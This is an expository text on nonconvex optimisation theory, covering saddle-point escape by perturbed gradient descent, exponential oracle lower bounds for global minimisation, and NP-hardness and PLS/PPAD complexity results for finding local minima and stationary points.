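A nudge fails if GD, starting from where the nudge lands, stays near the saddle for the whole waiting period. For x₁² - x₂² with step size ¼, GD has not escaped after t steps if it started with |x₂| below (2/3)^t. These starting points form a straight band that gets exponentially thinner as t grows. In general, the Hessian changes from point to point, which bends the band. Jin and colleagues compare its shape in three dimensions to a thin pancake, and their proof bounds its thickness without finding its shape.

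Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, simplified the argument. It starts from a bound on how far GD can travel without lowering f. By the descent lemma, a step of length s with η = 1/L lowers f by at least Ls²/2. If f falls by a total of F over T steps, the squared step lengths add up to at most 2F/L, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

distance travelled ≤ √(2TF/L).

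A path along which f barely falls therefore stays inside a small ball of radius S around the saddle. The settings make S small enough that the Hessian hardly changes inside the ball, so f is nearly quadratic there.

Suppose two runs of GD start near the saddle, separated by a distance w along the Hessian eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. If f were exactly quadratic, their separation would grow by a factor of at least 1 + √(ρε)/L per step, and so by at least 2^k over kL/√(ρε) steps. The small changes in the Hessian can reduce the final separation by at most half, so it is at least w·2^k/2. But two points inside a ball of radius S are at most 2S apart. If w is larger than 4S/2^k, at least one of the two paths must therefore leave the ball, and f must decrease along that path.

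The stuck points on any line parallel to this eigenvector therefore lie within an interval of length 4S/2^k, which halves with every additional L/√(ρε) steps.

It remains to compare the volume of the band with that of the ball from which the algorithm draws its nudge. The dimension enters here, because a high-dimensional ball has most of its volume close to any flat slice through its centre. A slice of fixed thickness contains a share of the volume that grows like √d. The probability that a nudge lands in the band is at most

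(L√d/√(ρε)) · k² · 2^(8-k).

Because of the factor 2^(-k), a small increase in k offsets a large increase in √d. With L = 10, ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a billion parameters, k = 50 makes the probability about 0.002. With a million times as many parameters, k = 60 makes it about 0.0025, and the waiting period grows only from 5,000 to 6,000 steps.

The last part of the proof bounds the number of steps. Where the gradient norm is above ε, each step lowers f by at least ε²/(2L). After a successful nudge, f falls by order √(ε³/ρ)/k³ over kL/√(ρε) steps, or an average of order ε²/(Lk⁴) per step. The total fall cannot exceed Δ, so the number of steps spent away from second-order stationary points is at most of order LΔk⁴/ε². The fourth power of the logarithm k appears because f falls more slowly near saddles.

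### Faster escapes and noisy gradients

A random nudge moves the point only slightly in the direction that leads away from the saddle. The algorithm in *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (Zhang and Li, 2021) first finds that direction and then makes a larger move along it. For a small displacement u from a saddle x̃, the difference ∇f(x̃ + u) - ∇f(x̃) is close to the Hessian times u. The algorithm starts with a random u, repeatedly subtracts 1/L times this difference, and rescales u to keep it small. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of u along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 - λ/L. The components with the most negative eigenvalues therefore grow fastest, and they dominate u after a number of rounds proportional to log d.

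For fixed ε, the larger move lowers f by an amount that does not shrink as d grows, whereas the guaranteed decrease after a random nudge shrinks like 1/log³ d. In simulations, the method typically needed less than a third as many iterations as perturbed gradient descent (PGD). Combined with a form of momentum, it finds an ε-second-order stationary point in about ε^(-1.75) log d iterations, ignoring constants and further factors of log(1/ε).

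No algorithm that uses only values and gradients can improve on the exponent 1.75. Every ε-second-order stationary point has a gradient norm of at most ε, so the October 2026 lower bound of ε^(-7/4) for finding a small gradient also applies to finding such a point. In this setting, ruling out strict saddles with clearly negative curvature takes longer than finding a small gradient by at most logarithmic factors.

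For noisy gradients, Jin and colleagues add a small Gaussian perturbation to every SGD step. Their bound on the number of steps depends on whether the gradient computed from each random sample is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. If it is, the bound is of order ε⁻⁴ up to logarithmic factors, the same as for SGD when the goal is only to reach a small gradient. If it isn't, random errors in the estimated curvature can be much larger, and the bound grows by a factor of d.

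The following table omits L, ρ, Δ and logarithms of 1/ε.

| Method | Gradients | Steps to an ε-second-order stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at every step, from 2015 | Exact or noisy | At least d⁴, times a power of 1/ε |
| PGD | Exact | ε⁻² log⁴ d |
| PGD with momentum | Exact | ε^(-1.75) log⁶ d |
| Zhang and Li | Exact | ε^(-1.75) log d |
| Perturbed SGD, Lipschitz samples | Noisy | ε⁻⁴ log¹⁵ d |
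| Zhang and Li, Lipschitz samples | Noisy | ε⁻⁴ log² d |
| Perturbed SGD, general samples | Noisy | dε⁻⁴, times logarithms |

The powers of the logarithm are not negligible. If the number of parameters d is one billion, the natural logarithm of d is about 21 and its fourth power is about 180,000. But the bounds on running time are upper limits for the worst case, and may not predict how long a typical run takes.

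### When the noise fades

Ordinary SGD already has noise from sampling, but this noise may be weak in the direction that leads away from a saddle, so adding more may still be useful. Jin and colleagues describe a result by Daneshmand and colleagues that relies only on sampling noise and assumes a minimum variance along the escape direction. In general this variance can be as small as order 1/d, and the number of steps then grows like d⁴ε⁻⁵.

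Many proofs that SGD avoids saddles assume that the noise always has at least some fixed average strength in every direction. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this assumption often fails. With n training examples, the sampling noise at any point lies in a space of at most n - 1 dimensions. A standard image model can have more than 10⁷ parameters and only about 10⁶ training images, which leaves many directions without noise. The noise can also vanish altogether at a stationary point.

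In the two-weight network from the first section, the loss on a training example with input uᵢ and target vᵢ is ½(abuᵢ - vᵢ)². At a = b = 0, the gradient of this loss is zero for every example, so SGD that starts there never moves.

Qiu and colleagues prove that SGD still avoids strict saddles with probability one if the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density. Their proof fixes the sequence of random samples in advance, which makes SGD a deterministic process with a different map at each step. The saddle need not be a fixed point of these maps, so the stable manifold theorem does not apply directly. A change of variables that depends on the sequence removes the leading random effects, and the trapped starting points again have measure zero. The result includes random reshuffling, the common practice of going through the dataset in a new random order on each pass.

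Chae and Kim (2026), in *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization*, study methods that average earlier points instead of lowering the learning rate on a fixed schedule. These methods track two points in d dimensions, so their state has 2d coordinates. The two points coincide after the first step, which confines the state to a set of measure zero. A theorem about almost every state in 2d dimensions might therefore not apply to any state the algorithm starts from. Chae and Kim avoid this problem by adding one random perturbation, which can be arbitrarily small. With exact gradients and a constant learning rate below 1/L, the perturbed method almost surely does not converge to a strict saddle.

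Both 2026 results extend the 2016 guarantee to algorithms closer to those in use, but neither limits how long an escape takes or rules out the long delays that Du and colleagues constructed. Du and colleagues expect SGD to need exponential time in the worst case unless its noise reaches every direction.

Another method, from *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026), uses no randomness. It adds a penalty for negative Hessian eigenvalues to the objective, so the new gradient is generally non-zero at a strict saddle of f. Computing the eigenvalues takes order d³ operations per step, which is too many for large networks. The guarantee also assumes that the penalty's gradient never cancels the original gradient along the path.

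### What the algorithm certifies

With high probability, PGD returns an ε-second-order stationary point, which can still be a strict saddle with weak negative curvature. For example, with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a saddle whose Hessian has a lowest eigenvalue of -0.05 qualifies.

Jin and colleagues also state an assumption that excludes such cases. It requires every point to have a gradient of at least a fixed size, a Hessian eigenvalue below a fixed negative number, or a local minimum nearby. If ε is small enough relative to these constants, PGD ends near a local minimum.

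That local minimum may be spurious. On the double well from the previous section, PGD that starts at x = 1 moves towards the spurious minimum at x = 0.960, adds a tiny perturbation and descends back towards the same minimum. Since f has not fallen enough, PGD stops in this shallower valley. To reach the other valley, it would have to climb a barrier of about 0.72, which requires much larger noise than PGD uses.

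Without an assumption about the saddles, the point an algorithm returns may not be a minimum. At the origin, the function f(x, y) = x² - y⁴ has zero gradient and a Hessian with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The origin is therefore an exact second-order stationary point, even though f decreases in both directions along the y-axis. Deciding whether a stationary point is a local minimum is NP-hard in general when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

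GD leaves this saddle from any nearby start with y ≠ 0, but slowly. With step size ¼, each step changes y to y + y³. Starting from y = 0.01, GD takes about 5,000 steps to reach y = 1, compared with 12 steps for x₁² - x₂². Starting from y = 10⁻⁶, it takes about 500 billion steps, compared with 35. PGD stops long before that because f barely decreases during the waiting period after a small nudge.

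The function x² - y⁴ has no lowest value, but adding y⁶ gives it one without changing the gradient or Hessian at the origin. The resulting function, f = x² - y⁴ + y⁶, has global minima at x = 0 and y ≈ ±0.816, where f is about -0.148. PGD that starts at the origin with a small enough ε still returns the origin, where f = 0.

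## Why does a general global guarantee cost exponentially many evaluations?

Another algorithm could do better than PGD on x² - y⁴ + y⁶, but it would fail on some other function. Nemirovsky and Yudin proved that an algorithm which learns about f only through oracle calls needs a number of calls exponential in the dimension d to come within ε of f* on every smooth function. They proved this by placing a dip in a region the algorithm has not visited.

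### A dip in an unvisited cell

Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves a simple version for functions on the unit cube [0, 1]^d. The functions only have to be Lipschitz with constant L, meaning f itself changes by at most L times the distance moved, where distance is the largest change in any single coordinate (the maximum norm). Each call returns the value f(x), and the algorithm must end with a point whose value is within ε of f*.

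We divide each side of the cube into p equal parts, which gives p^d cells of side 1/p, and answer every query with f(x) = 0. If the number of queries plus one is less than p^d, then after the algorithm returns a point, there is a cell whose interior contains neither that point nor any query. We define f to be 0 outside this cell and, inside it, -L times the distance to the cell's boundary. This gives f a pyramid-shaped dip, with its lowest value, -L/(2p), at the centre of the cell.

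The function belongs to the class and is consistent with every answer the algorithm received. The algorithm returned a point where f = 0, so its error is L/(2p), which exceeds ε when p < L/(2ε). An algorithm that succeeds on every function in the class therefore needs about (L/(2ε))^d calls.

Theorists call this a resisting oracle, because whoever answers the queries chooses the function only after the algorithm has stopped. Choosing late is valid if the algorithm is deterministic, because its queries then depend only on earlier answers. If run on the chosen function, it would make the same queries and return the same point. Lecture slides from Stanford (2020) describe an equivalent strategy of finding two functions that give the same answers but have no acceptable output in common. Two functions with dips in different unvisited cells form such a pair, since no point lies in both dips.

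With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and d = 10, the bound (L/(2ε))^d is 10²⁰. More exactly, dividing each side into 99 parts gives about 9 × 10¹⁹ cells, with dips of depth 1/99, just over 0.01. A computer making a billion calls per second would need almost 3,000 years to visit every cell.

Even with a loose tolerance, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with d. With L = 2, f varies by at most 2 over the cube. If ε = 0.4, a fifth of that range, splitting each side in two gives cells large enough to contain a dip of depth ½, which exceeds ε. In 100 dimensions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such cells, more than 10³⁰.

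Keeping L fixed as d grows is a strict assumption, because L limits the sum of the absolute values of all d partial derivatives. If each partial derivative can instead be as large as 1, Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional $C^r$-functions*, shows that the number of evaluations needed lies between (cd/ε)^d and (Cd/ε)^d for constants c and C, so the base grows with d too.

### Grid search is almost optimal

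For the same example, a uniform grid search divides each side of the cube into 100 parts and evaluates f at the centre of each of the 10²⁰ cells. Every point of the cube is within 1/200 of a centre, so the best centre has a value within 2 × 1/200 = 0.01 of f*. Since at least 9 × 10¹⁹ evaluations are necessary to guarantee this accuracy, no algorithm can reduce the number by more than about a tenth. Nesterov concludes that the uniform grid is optimal in the worst case.

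The grid fixes all its points in advance, but choosing each point based on earlier answers would not help on the dip functions, because every answer is 0 until a query lands in the dip. *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes* (Krieg, 2026) gives a general version of this result, which goes back to Wasilkowski and Novak. It applies to any class of functions, such as the Lipschitz functions, that contains -f whenever it contains f and contains all averages of its members. With n queries, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below E/2 in estimating f*, where E is the largest value that a function in the class can reach while being zero at all n query points, with the points placed to make E as small as possible. An algorithm that fixes its points in advance can guarantee an error of at most E.

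Estimating the number f* without finding a point that attains it is only slightly easier. After a grid search, f* lies between the best value found and L/(2p) below it, so reporting the midpoint halves the error. In the example, this reduces the number of calls to 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷.

If the algorithm has no bound on L, no number of calls is enough, because the dip can be arbitrarily narrow. *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* (2024) proves that no algorithm can use oracle calls to compute f*, or a point within ε of it, for continuous functions in general.

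### Gradients do not reveal the dip

If we replace the pyramid with a slightly smaller dip that has rounded edges, f is constant around every query point, so its gradient, Hessian and all higher derivatives are zero there. Carmon and colleagues note that Nemirovsky and Yudin's exponential bound holds even if each query returns all the derivatives.

The function doesn't have to be flat outside the dip. It could be a shallow convex bowl on the ten-dimensional cube, rising by 0.04 from its centre to the corners, with a pyramid-shaped dip of Lipschitz constant 1 added to it. If the dip is more than 0.05 deep, its lowest point is more than 0.01 below the bottom of the bowl, wherever the dip is. Dividing each side of the cube into nine parts gives about 3.5 billion cells, each large enough to hold a dip 0.056 deep. Unless its path crosses the cell containing the dip, gradient descent gets the same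 gradients as it would without the dip and goes to the bottom of the bowl.

### Random queries

For a randomised algorithm, we draw the function at random beforehand, as Carmon and colleagues did with their chains. The dip is equally likely to be in any of N cells. Until a query lands in that cell, every answer is 0 and rules out only the cell queried. The T queries and the returned point lie in at most T + 1 cells, so the chance of success is at most (T + 1)/N. This chance is an average over the N positions of the dip, so for at least one position the chance of success is no higher than the average. Krieg attributes the averaging step to Bakhvalov.

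With 9 × 10¹⁹ cells, a million random restarts of gradient descent have about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of success. A 50% chance would require about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ calls.

*The Complexity of Convex Optimization with Mismatched Geometry* (2026) applies the same remedy to convex functions. Its hard function is a smoothed maximum of the coordinates, each shifted by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution. Because this distribution is memoryless, earlier answers show only that each remaining shift exceeds a known threshold, not by how much.

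Randomness can help a great deal when good points are common. In an extreme example from Krieg, adapted here to minimisation, each function on [0, 1] takes its lowest value c everywhere except at finitely many points, where it is higher. One random query returns c with probability one. If the values can be anything from 0 to 1, a deterministic algorithm's worst-case error in estimating c never falls below ½, because every query may land on an exceptional point.

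This class is not symmetric, since turning one of its functions upside down gives a function that is at its highest value almost everywhere. For symmetric and convex classes, Krieg proved that the best deterministic algorithm with 8n - 1 queries has an error at most of order n² times that of the best randomised algorithm with n queries. In some of these classes, randomness reduces the error by a factor of nearly n^(3/2). Earlier work had shown that randomness does not help for Hölder classes, which limit how fast a function or one of its derivatives can change and include the Lipschitz functions.

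### What smoothness buys

Smoothness makes a narrow dip shallower. If f is L-smooth, L now limits how fast the gradient changes. A dip of radius r has zero slope at its edge and at its centre. Moving inwards, the slope can steepen at rate L over the outer half of the radius, reaching at most Lr/2, but must flatten over the inner half. The average slope is therefore at most Lr/4, and the depth at most Lr²/4. A dip deeper than ε must have a radius above 2√(ε/L).

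This settles the question of the general guarantee defined in the first section, for L-smooth functions on the whole space with a global minimum within distance R of the starting point x₀. Answer every call with a value of 0 and zero derivatives. Draw a ball of radius r around each query and around the returned point. If there are fewer than (R/r)^d of these balls, their total volume is too small to fill the ball of radius R around x₀. Some point in that large ball is therefore at least r away from every query and from the output, and a dip centred there goes unnoticed. With r just above 2√(ε/L), the number of calls needed is about

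(R/r)^d = (LR²/(4ε))^(d/2).

For L = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10¹² evaluations in ten dimensions and 10¹²⁰ in a hundred. The number grows faster than any polynomial in d, L, R and 1/ε, so no method can guarantee global convergence in general with only polynomially many evaluations.

A simple search again comes close to the bound. The gradient is zero at the global minimum z, so f(x) is at most f* + (L/2)‖x - z‖², and any query within √(2ε/L) of z has a value within ε of f*. Covering the ball of radius R this densely takes at most (1 + R√(2L/ε))^d points. Both bounds grow like ε^(-d/2) as ε shrinks, compared with ε^(-d) for functions that are only Lipschitz.

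If the first k derivatives are bounded, the depth of a dip is of order r^k and the exponent becomes d/k. Krieg's 2018 paper proves upper and lower bounds of the form (constant × √d × ε^(-1/k))^d on the unit cube, for functions whose directional derivatives up to order k are at most 1. The factor √d arises because high-dimensional balls have small volume, so for any n points in the cube, some point of the cube is at least √d/(5n^(1/d)) away from all of them. For a fixed small ε, the number of calls therefore grows like d^(d/2), faster than exponentially.

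Krieg's upper bound uses a grid with a small cloud of points around each grid point. Differences between values in a cloud estimate the derivatives, which give a Taylor polynomial that approximates f in each cell. The method therefore reconstructs the whole function. Estimating only the lowest value to within ε still takes at least as many function values as reconstructing all of f to within 2ε.

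The following table gives the factor by which ε^(-d/k) increases when ε becomes a hundred times smaller.

| Number of bounded derivatives, k | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 100 | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 100 |

When k is as large as d, the factor is harmless. Rudi, Marteau-Ferey and Bach (2024), in *Finding global minima via kernel approximations*, developed a method for such functions. It searches for the largest c for which f - c is a sum of squares of smooth functions, and checks this condition at n random points. This search is a convex problem. If f has at least d + 3 derivatives and finitely many global minima, each with a positive definite Hessian, the error falls as n^(-1/2) in every dimension.

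The constants still depend on the dimension d, and typically grow exponentially with it. For a function with a single global minimum, Rudi and colleagues need only C log(1/ε) evaluations, but C can also be exponential in d. Even infinite smoothness is not enough to avoid exponential growth. Krieg cites a 2009 proof by Novak and Woźniakowski that reconstructing functions with infinitely many derivatives, all at most 1, takes a number of values exponential in d. A different condition avoids exponential growth by requiring that, for each order, the maximum sizes of all the derivatives of that order, divided by certain factorials, add up to at most 1.

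### What one call can rule out

Minimising a convex function on the unit cube with the same L = 2, ε = 0.01 and d = 10 takes about 116 gradients instead of 10²⁰ function values. By the tangent inequality from the first section, f(y) cannot be lower than f(x) if ∇f(x)·(y - x) is positive, so the gradient at a query x rules out the half-space on its uphill side. The centre-of-gravity method always queries the centre of gravity of the remaining region, so each cut removes at least 1/e of that region's volume, or about 37%.

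The number 116 comes from comparing volumes. Moving any point of the cube 99.5% of the way to the global minimum reduces its gap to f* from at most 2 to at most 0.01. Points with values within 0.01 of f* therefore fill at least 0.005¹⁰ of the cube. After 116 cuts the remaining region is smaller than this, so some cut has removed one of these points. The query that produced that cut has a value at least as low as the removed point's.

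Carmon and colleagues give the general number of calls as d log(1/ε), up to a constant. *Convex Optimization* (2014) similarly notes that the error can fall exponentially once the number of calls exceeds the dimension. For smooth convex functions, a momentum method also needs at most on the order of √L·R/√ε calls, regardless of dimension.

Without convexity, a query to a Lipschitz function rules out only a small region. If f(x) equals the best value found so far, any point whose value is lower by more than ε must be more than ε/L away from x. The query therefore excludes a cube of side 2ε/L, which takes up 10⁻²⁰ of the unit cube in the example.

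A query that returns a higher value rules out a larger region, because the excluded distance grows to (g + ε)/L when f(x) is g above the best value. The number of queries needed to minimise a particular function therefore depends on how much of the cube has values close to f*. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) makes this precise by dividing the domain into layers by how far f is above f*, and counting how many well-separated points fit into each layer. On a flat function with one shallow dip, nearly the whole cube belongs to the layer with values closest to f*. For a cone that rises at rate L in every direction, the number of points per layer is exponential in d but does not depend on ε, and the number of layers grows only like log(1/ε).

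Finding a small gradient is trivial on a flat function with a hidden dip, since the gradient is usually zero at the first query. On any L-smooth function, gradient descent reaches a small gradient in a number of steps that does not depend on d, because any stationary point is acceptable. For objectives that are not smooth, even this easier task can take exponentially many queries.

The number of evaluations also becomes exponential in the dimension d if the stationary point has to lie in a given region. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, report a lower bound for finding a gradient of size at most ε inside a box that extends R in each direction from the origin and contains at least one stationary point. If the Hessian has Lipschitz constant ρ, the bound is of order (ρR²/ε)^(d/2). For example, a function could have a slope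 slightly steeper than ε across the whole box except around one small, hidden flat spot. Gradient descent follows the slope out of the box and may find a stationary point elsewhere, but nothing directs it to the flat spot.

### Are the hard functions too artificial to matter?

The bound relies on functions that are constant except in one cell out of 10²⁰. Nobody trains a model with such a loss, so these functions are a poor guide to how long training takes. The bound rules out a single efficient algorithm for the whole class, but it does not show that a given training loss is hard to minimise.

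It also applies only to algorithms that evaluate f without using its formula. According to course notes from Stanford (2019), proving that an explicitly given function takes a long time to optimise is usually beyond current complexity theory, so results about formulas tend to be conditional, in the form of NP-hardness. In the oracle model, theorists can often prove lower bounds unconditionally.

The objection does not restore the general guarantee. An algorithm that makes few oracle calls fails on almost all the dip functions, and a dip can be added to a realistic loss as well as to a flat one, provided the loss is not already at the limit of what L allows. Even if gradient descent reaches the global minimum of some network's loss, it would have received the same values and gradients from another function in the class that has a deeper dip elsewhere. The oracle calls alone therefore cannot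 prove that training has succeeded unless f* is known.

More derivatives would not exclude the second function, because the dip can be infinitely smooth. An assumption that connects the gradient at one point to values far away can exclude it, as convexity does. Danilova and colleagues conclude that minimising high-dimensional non-convex functions to reasonable accuracy is practically impossible without additional assumptions, and they survey several that are weaker than convexity. *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* shows that an algorithm can converge to the global minimum even when the function is only continuous, if it is given a basin of attraction, roughly a region from which the minimum can be reached.

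## Does knowing the formula of the objective make the problem easier?

The oracle bound does not cover algorithms that use the formula of f. For example, the formula of a dip function specifies where the dip is, so an algorithm can read off the location without evaluating f. Every training loss also has a formula, determined by the network's architecture and the training data.

For other formulas, no efficient method of this kind is known, and there is strong evidence that none exists. Minimising an explicit formula is NP-hard in general, and so are recognising a local minimum and fitting some very small neural networks to data.

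### Counting steps instead of oracle calls

Theorists count the steps an algorithm takes once it has the formula and compare them with the length of the input, the number of digits needed to write the formula down. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps polynomial in this length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group. Even 1,000 users can form more than 10⁴¹ different groups of 20.

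A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Theorists prove that a problem is NP-hard by using a reduction, a fast translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one.

Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*, give a short reduction for global minimisation. The subset sum problem asks whether some of the positive integers d₁, ..., d_n add up to a target d₀. They minimise

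(d₁y₁ + ... + d_n y_n - d₀)² + y₁(1 - y₁) + ... + y_n(1 - y_n)

with every yⱼ between 0 and 1. The lowest value is 0 exactly when a suitable subset exists, because each yⱼ must then be 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers must add up to d₀. Squaring each term yⱼ(1 - yⱼ) makes the limits on yⱼ unnecessary and gives a smooth polynomial on the whole space. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, this polynomial is 0 at (1, 0, 1). For the target 12 it is positive everywhere. With 100 numbers there are about 10³⁰ subsets, although the formula fits on a page.

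Murty and Kabadi also give a function of four variables that attains the value 0 only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The theorem was still unproved in 1987, so nobody then knew whether the function attained 0, even though they had its formula.

All these hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. In a post dated 3 December 2026, Fortnow calls the question the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. These proofs don't settle P ≠ NP, though researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for it since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

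### Recognising a local minimum

Murty and Kabadi's main result concerns local minima. Take a symmetric matrix M of integers and define

f(x) = the sum over all i and j of M_ij xᵢ² xⱼ².

Every term has degree four, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin. The origin is therefore a second-order stationary point for every M. PGD is only guaranteed to find an approximate second-order stationary point, so it may return the origin.

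The origin is a local minimum of f exactly when the matrix M is copositive, meaning that z·Mz is never negative when every zᵢ is at least zero. Substituting zᵢ = xᵢ² turns f into z·Mz. If M is copositive, f is never negative, and since f = 0 at the origin, the origin is a global minimum. If M is not copositive, f is negative at some point x. Since f(tx) = t⁴f(x), it is also negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not a local minimum. An algorithm that recognises local minima would therefore also recognise copositive matrices.

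If z could have negative entries, testing whether z·Mz is ever negative would take about n³ steps. Requiring z ≥ 0 makes the problem NP-hard. Murty and Kabadi proved this by a reduction from subset sum that needs matrix entries with many digits. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) gives a shorter argument that also works for small entries. It starts from the problem of finding a stable set of size r in a graph. In a network of friendships, this would be a set of r people, no two of whom are friends.

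Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of friends and 0 elsewhere, I the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones. Let k = r - ½ and M = k(A + I) - J. Given a stable set of s people, set zᵢ = 1/s for its members and 0 for everyone else. Then z·Mz = k/s - 1, which is negative if s > k. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, a nonnegative z can give a negative value only if there is a stable set of more than k people. So M is copositive exactly when the graph has no stable set of size r.

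Three people are enough to show both cases, with r = 2 and k = 1.5. If all three are friends, every entry of M is ½ and f = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)², which has a minimum at the origin. If persons 1 and 3 are not friends, M₁₃ becomes -1 and f(t, 0, t) = -t⁴, so the origin is not a minimum. The two cases are easy to tell apart with three people, but no known algorithm can do so efficiently for every large graph.

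### Finding a local minimum

An algorithm may be able to find a local minimum even if it cannot recognise every one. It could look for one that is easy to verify, such as a point where all Hessian eigenvalues are positive. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis asked whether this is possible for a quadratic function on a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides), where a local minimum always exists.

Ahmadi and Zhang proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a point within distance cⁿ of a local minimum of a quadratic function over a polytope, even when given the function's formula. Here n is the number of variables and c is any constant. With c = 2 and n = 100, that distance is about 10³⁰.

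Their proof minimises the quadratic z·Mz from the stable set argument, subject to z ≥ 0 and z₁ + ... + z_n ≤ B. If the graph has no stable set of size r, the quadratic is positive everywhere except at the origin. Moving any other point towards the origin lowers the quadratic, so the origin is the only local minimum. If the graph has such a stable set, every local minimum lies on the far side of the region, where the zᵢ add up to B. This is because moving away from the origin lowers the quadratic where it is negative, until the point reaches the far side, and moving towards the origin lowers it where it is positive. A further argument excludes points where the quadratic is zero. With B about 3cⁿ√n, the far side is at least 3cⁿ from the origin. Finding a point within cⁿ of any local minimum is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart and so solve the stable set problem.

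In both cases, the origin is a stationary point and is trivial to find, but finding a minimum is hard. The region also grows exponentially with n, so the huge permitted error helps less than it seems to.

In *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) classify these questions for polynomials without constraints. Some of the cubic cases reduce to semidefinite programs, which are convex.

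| Question | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this point a local minimum? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Does f have a stationary point? | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does f have a second-order stationary point? | Polynomial time | Semidefinite programs | NP-hard |
| Does f have a local minimum? | Polynomial time | Semidefinite programs | NP-hard |

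Knowing the formula helps for cubics, since an algorithm can find a local minimum by solving convex problems built from the coefficients. Deciding whether a cubic has a stationary point is harder than deciding whether it has a local minimum, even though every local minimum is stationary. The hard cubics have the form y₀q₀(x) + ... + y_n q_n(x), where each qᵢ is quadratic. The derivative with respect to yᵢ is qᵢ(x), so a stationary point must satisfy qᵢ(x) = 0 for every i. Equations such as xᵢ² = 1 force each xᵢ to be 1 or -1, which lets the system encode a problem about dividing a graph in two.

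This does not contradict the guarantee that gradient descent reaches a small gradient, because that guarantee assumes f has a lower bound and these cubics have none. A training loss such as squared error has a lower bound, so it always has points with an arbitrarily small gradient.

### Stationary points and digits of accuracy

When a solution always exists and is easy to check, finding one cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which would mean that "no" answers to NP problems also have short proofs. Theorists therefore compare such search problems with each other, using classes based on why a solution must exist.

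For PLS (Polynomial Local Search), the input is a short program that assigns each of 2ⁿ points a height and a neighbour, and the task is to find a point whose neighbour is no lower. Such a point always exists because a descent through finitely many points has to end. Moving from neighbour to neighbour always finds one, but it can take exponentially many steps.

Every PPAD problem has a solution because a path with a beginning must have an end. A short program describes arrows between 2ⁿ points, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of another. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is a well-known problem in this class.

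In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (Continuous Local Search) for problems that involve descent on a continuous function. Every problem in CLS is in both PLS and PPAD, and they conjectured that some problems in both classes are not in CLS.

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020). They proved that every problem that belongs to both PPAD and PLS reduces to finding a point where gradient descent stops on a bounded region, given short programs that compute f and its gradient. This holds even when the region is a square in the plane. It follows that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

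Without a bounded region, the problem is at least as hard. *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) proves that finding an ε-stationary point is PLS-complete in two or more dimensions, meaning that it is in PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it. The proof defines f on a square and repeats it across the plane. The slopes in each square lead into two small boxes, and the only stationary points are inside these boxes, at places that encode solutions to a PLS-complete problem. A bounded region makes the search easier because a boundary point also counts as a solution if going further downhill would leave the region.

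The same construction gives an unconditional lower bound on oracle queries. In two dimensions, finding an ε-stationary point takes on the order of 1/ε queries for values and gradients, compared with 1/√ε for the corresponding problem on a square. Both bounds are tight up to a constant factor because there are algorithms that match them.

These results seem to conflict with the bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps for gradient descent. The difference is in how the two theories measure the size of the problem. A complexity theorist counts the digits of ε, so ε = 10⁻¹⁶ adds only about 16 digits to the input, and a polynomial-time algorithm may take only polynomially more steps for each extra digit. Gradient descent may take 100 times as many. With L = 10 and Δ = 1, the bound grows as follows:

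| ε | Steps of gradient descent |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 200,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10³³ |

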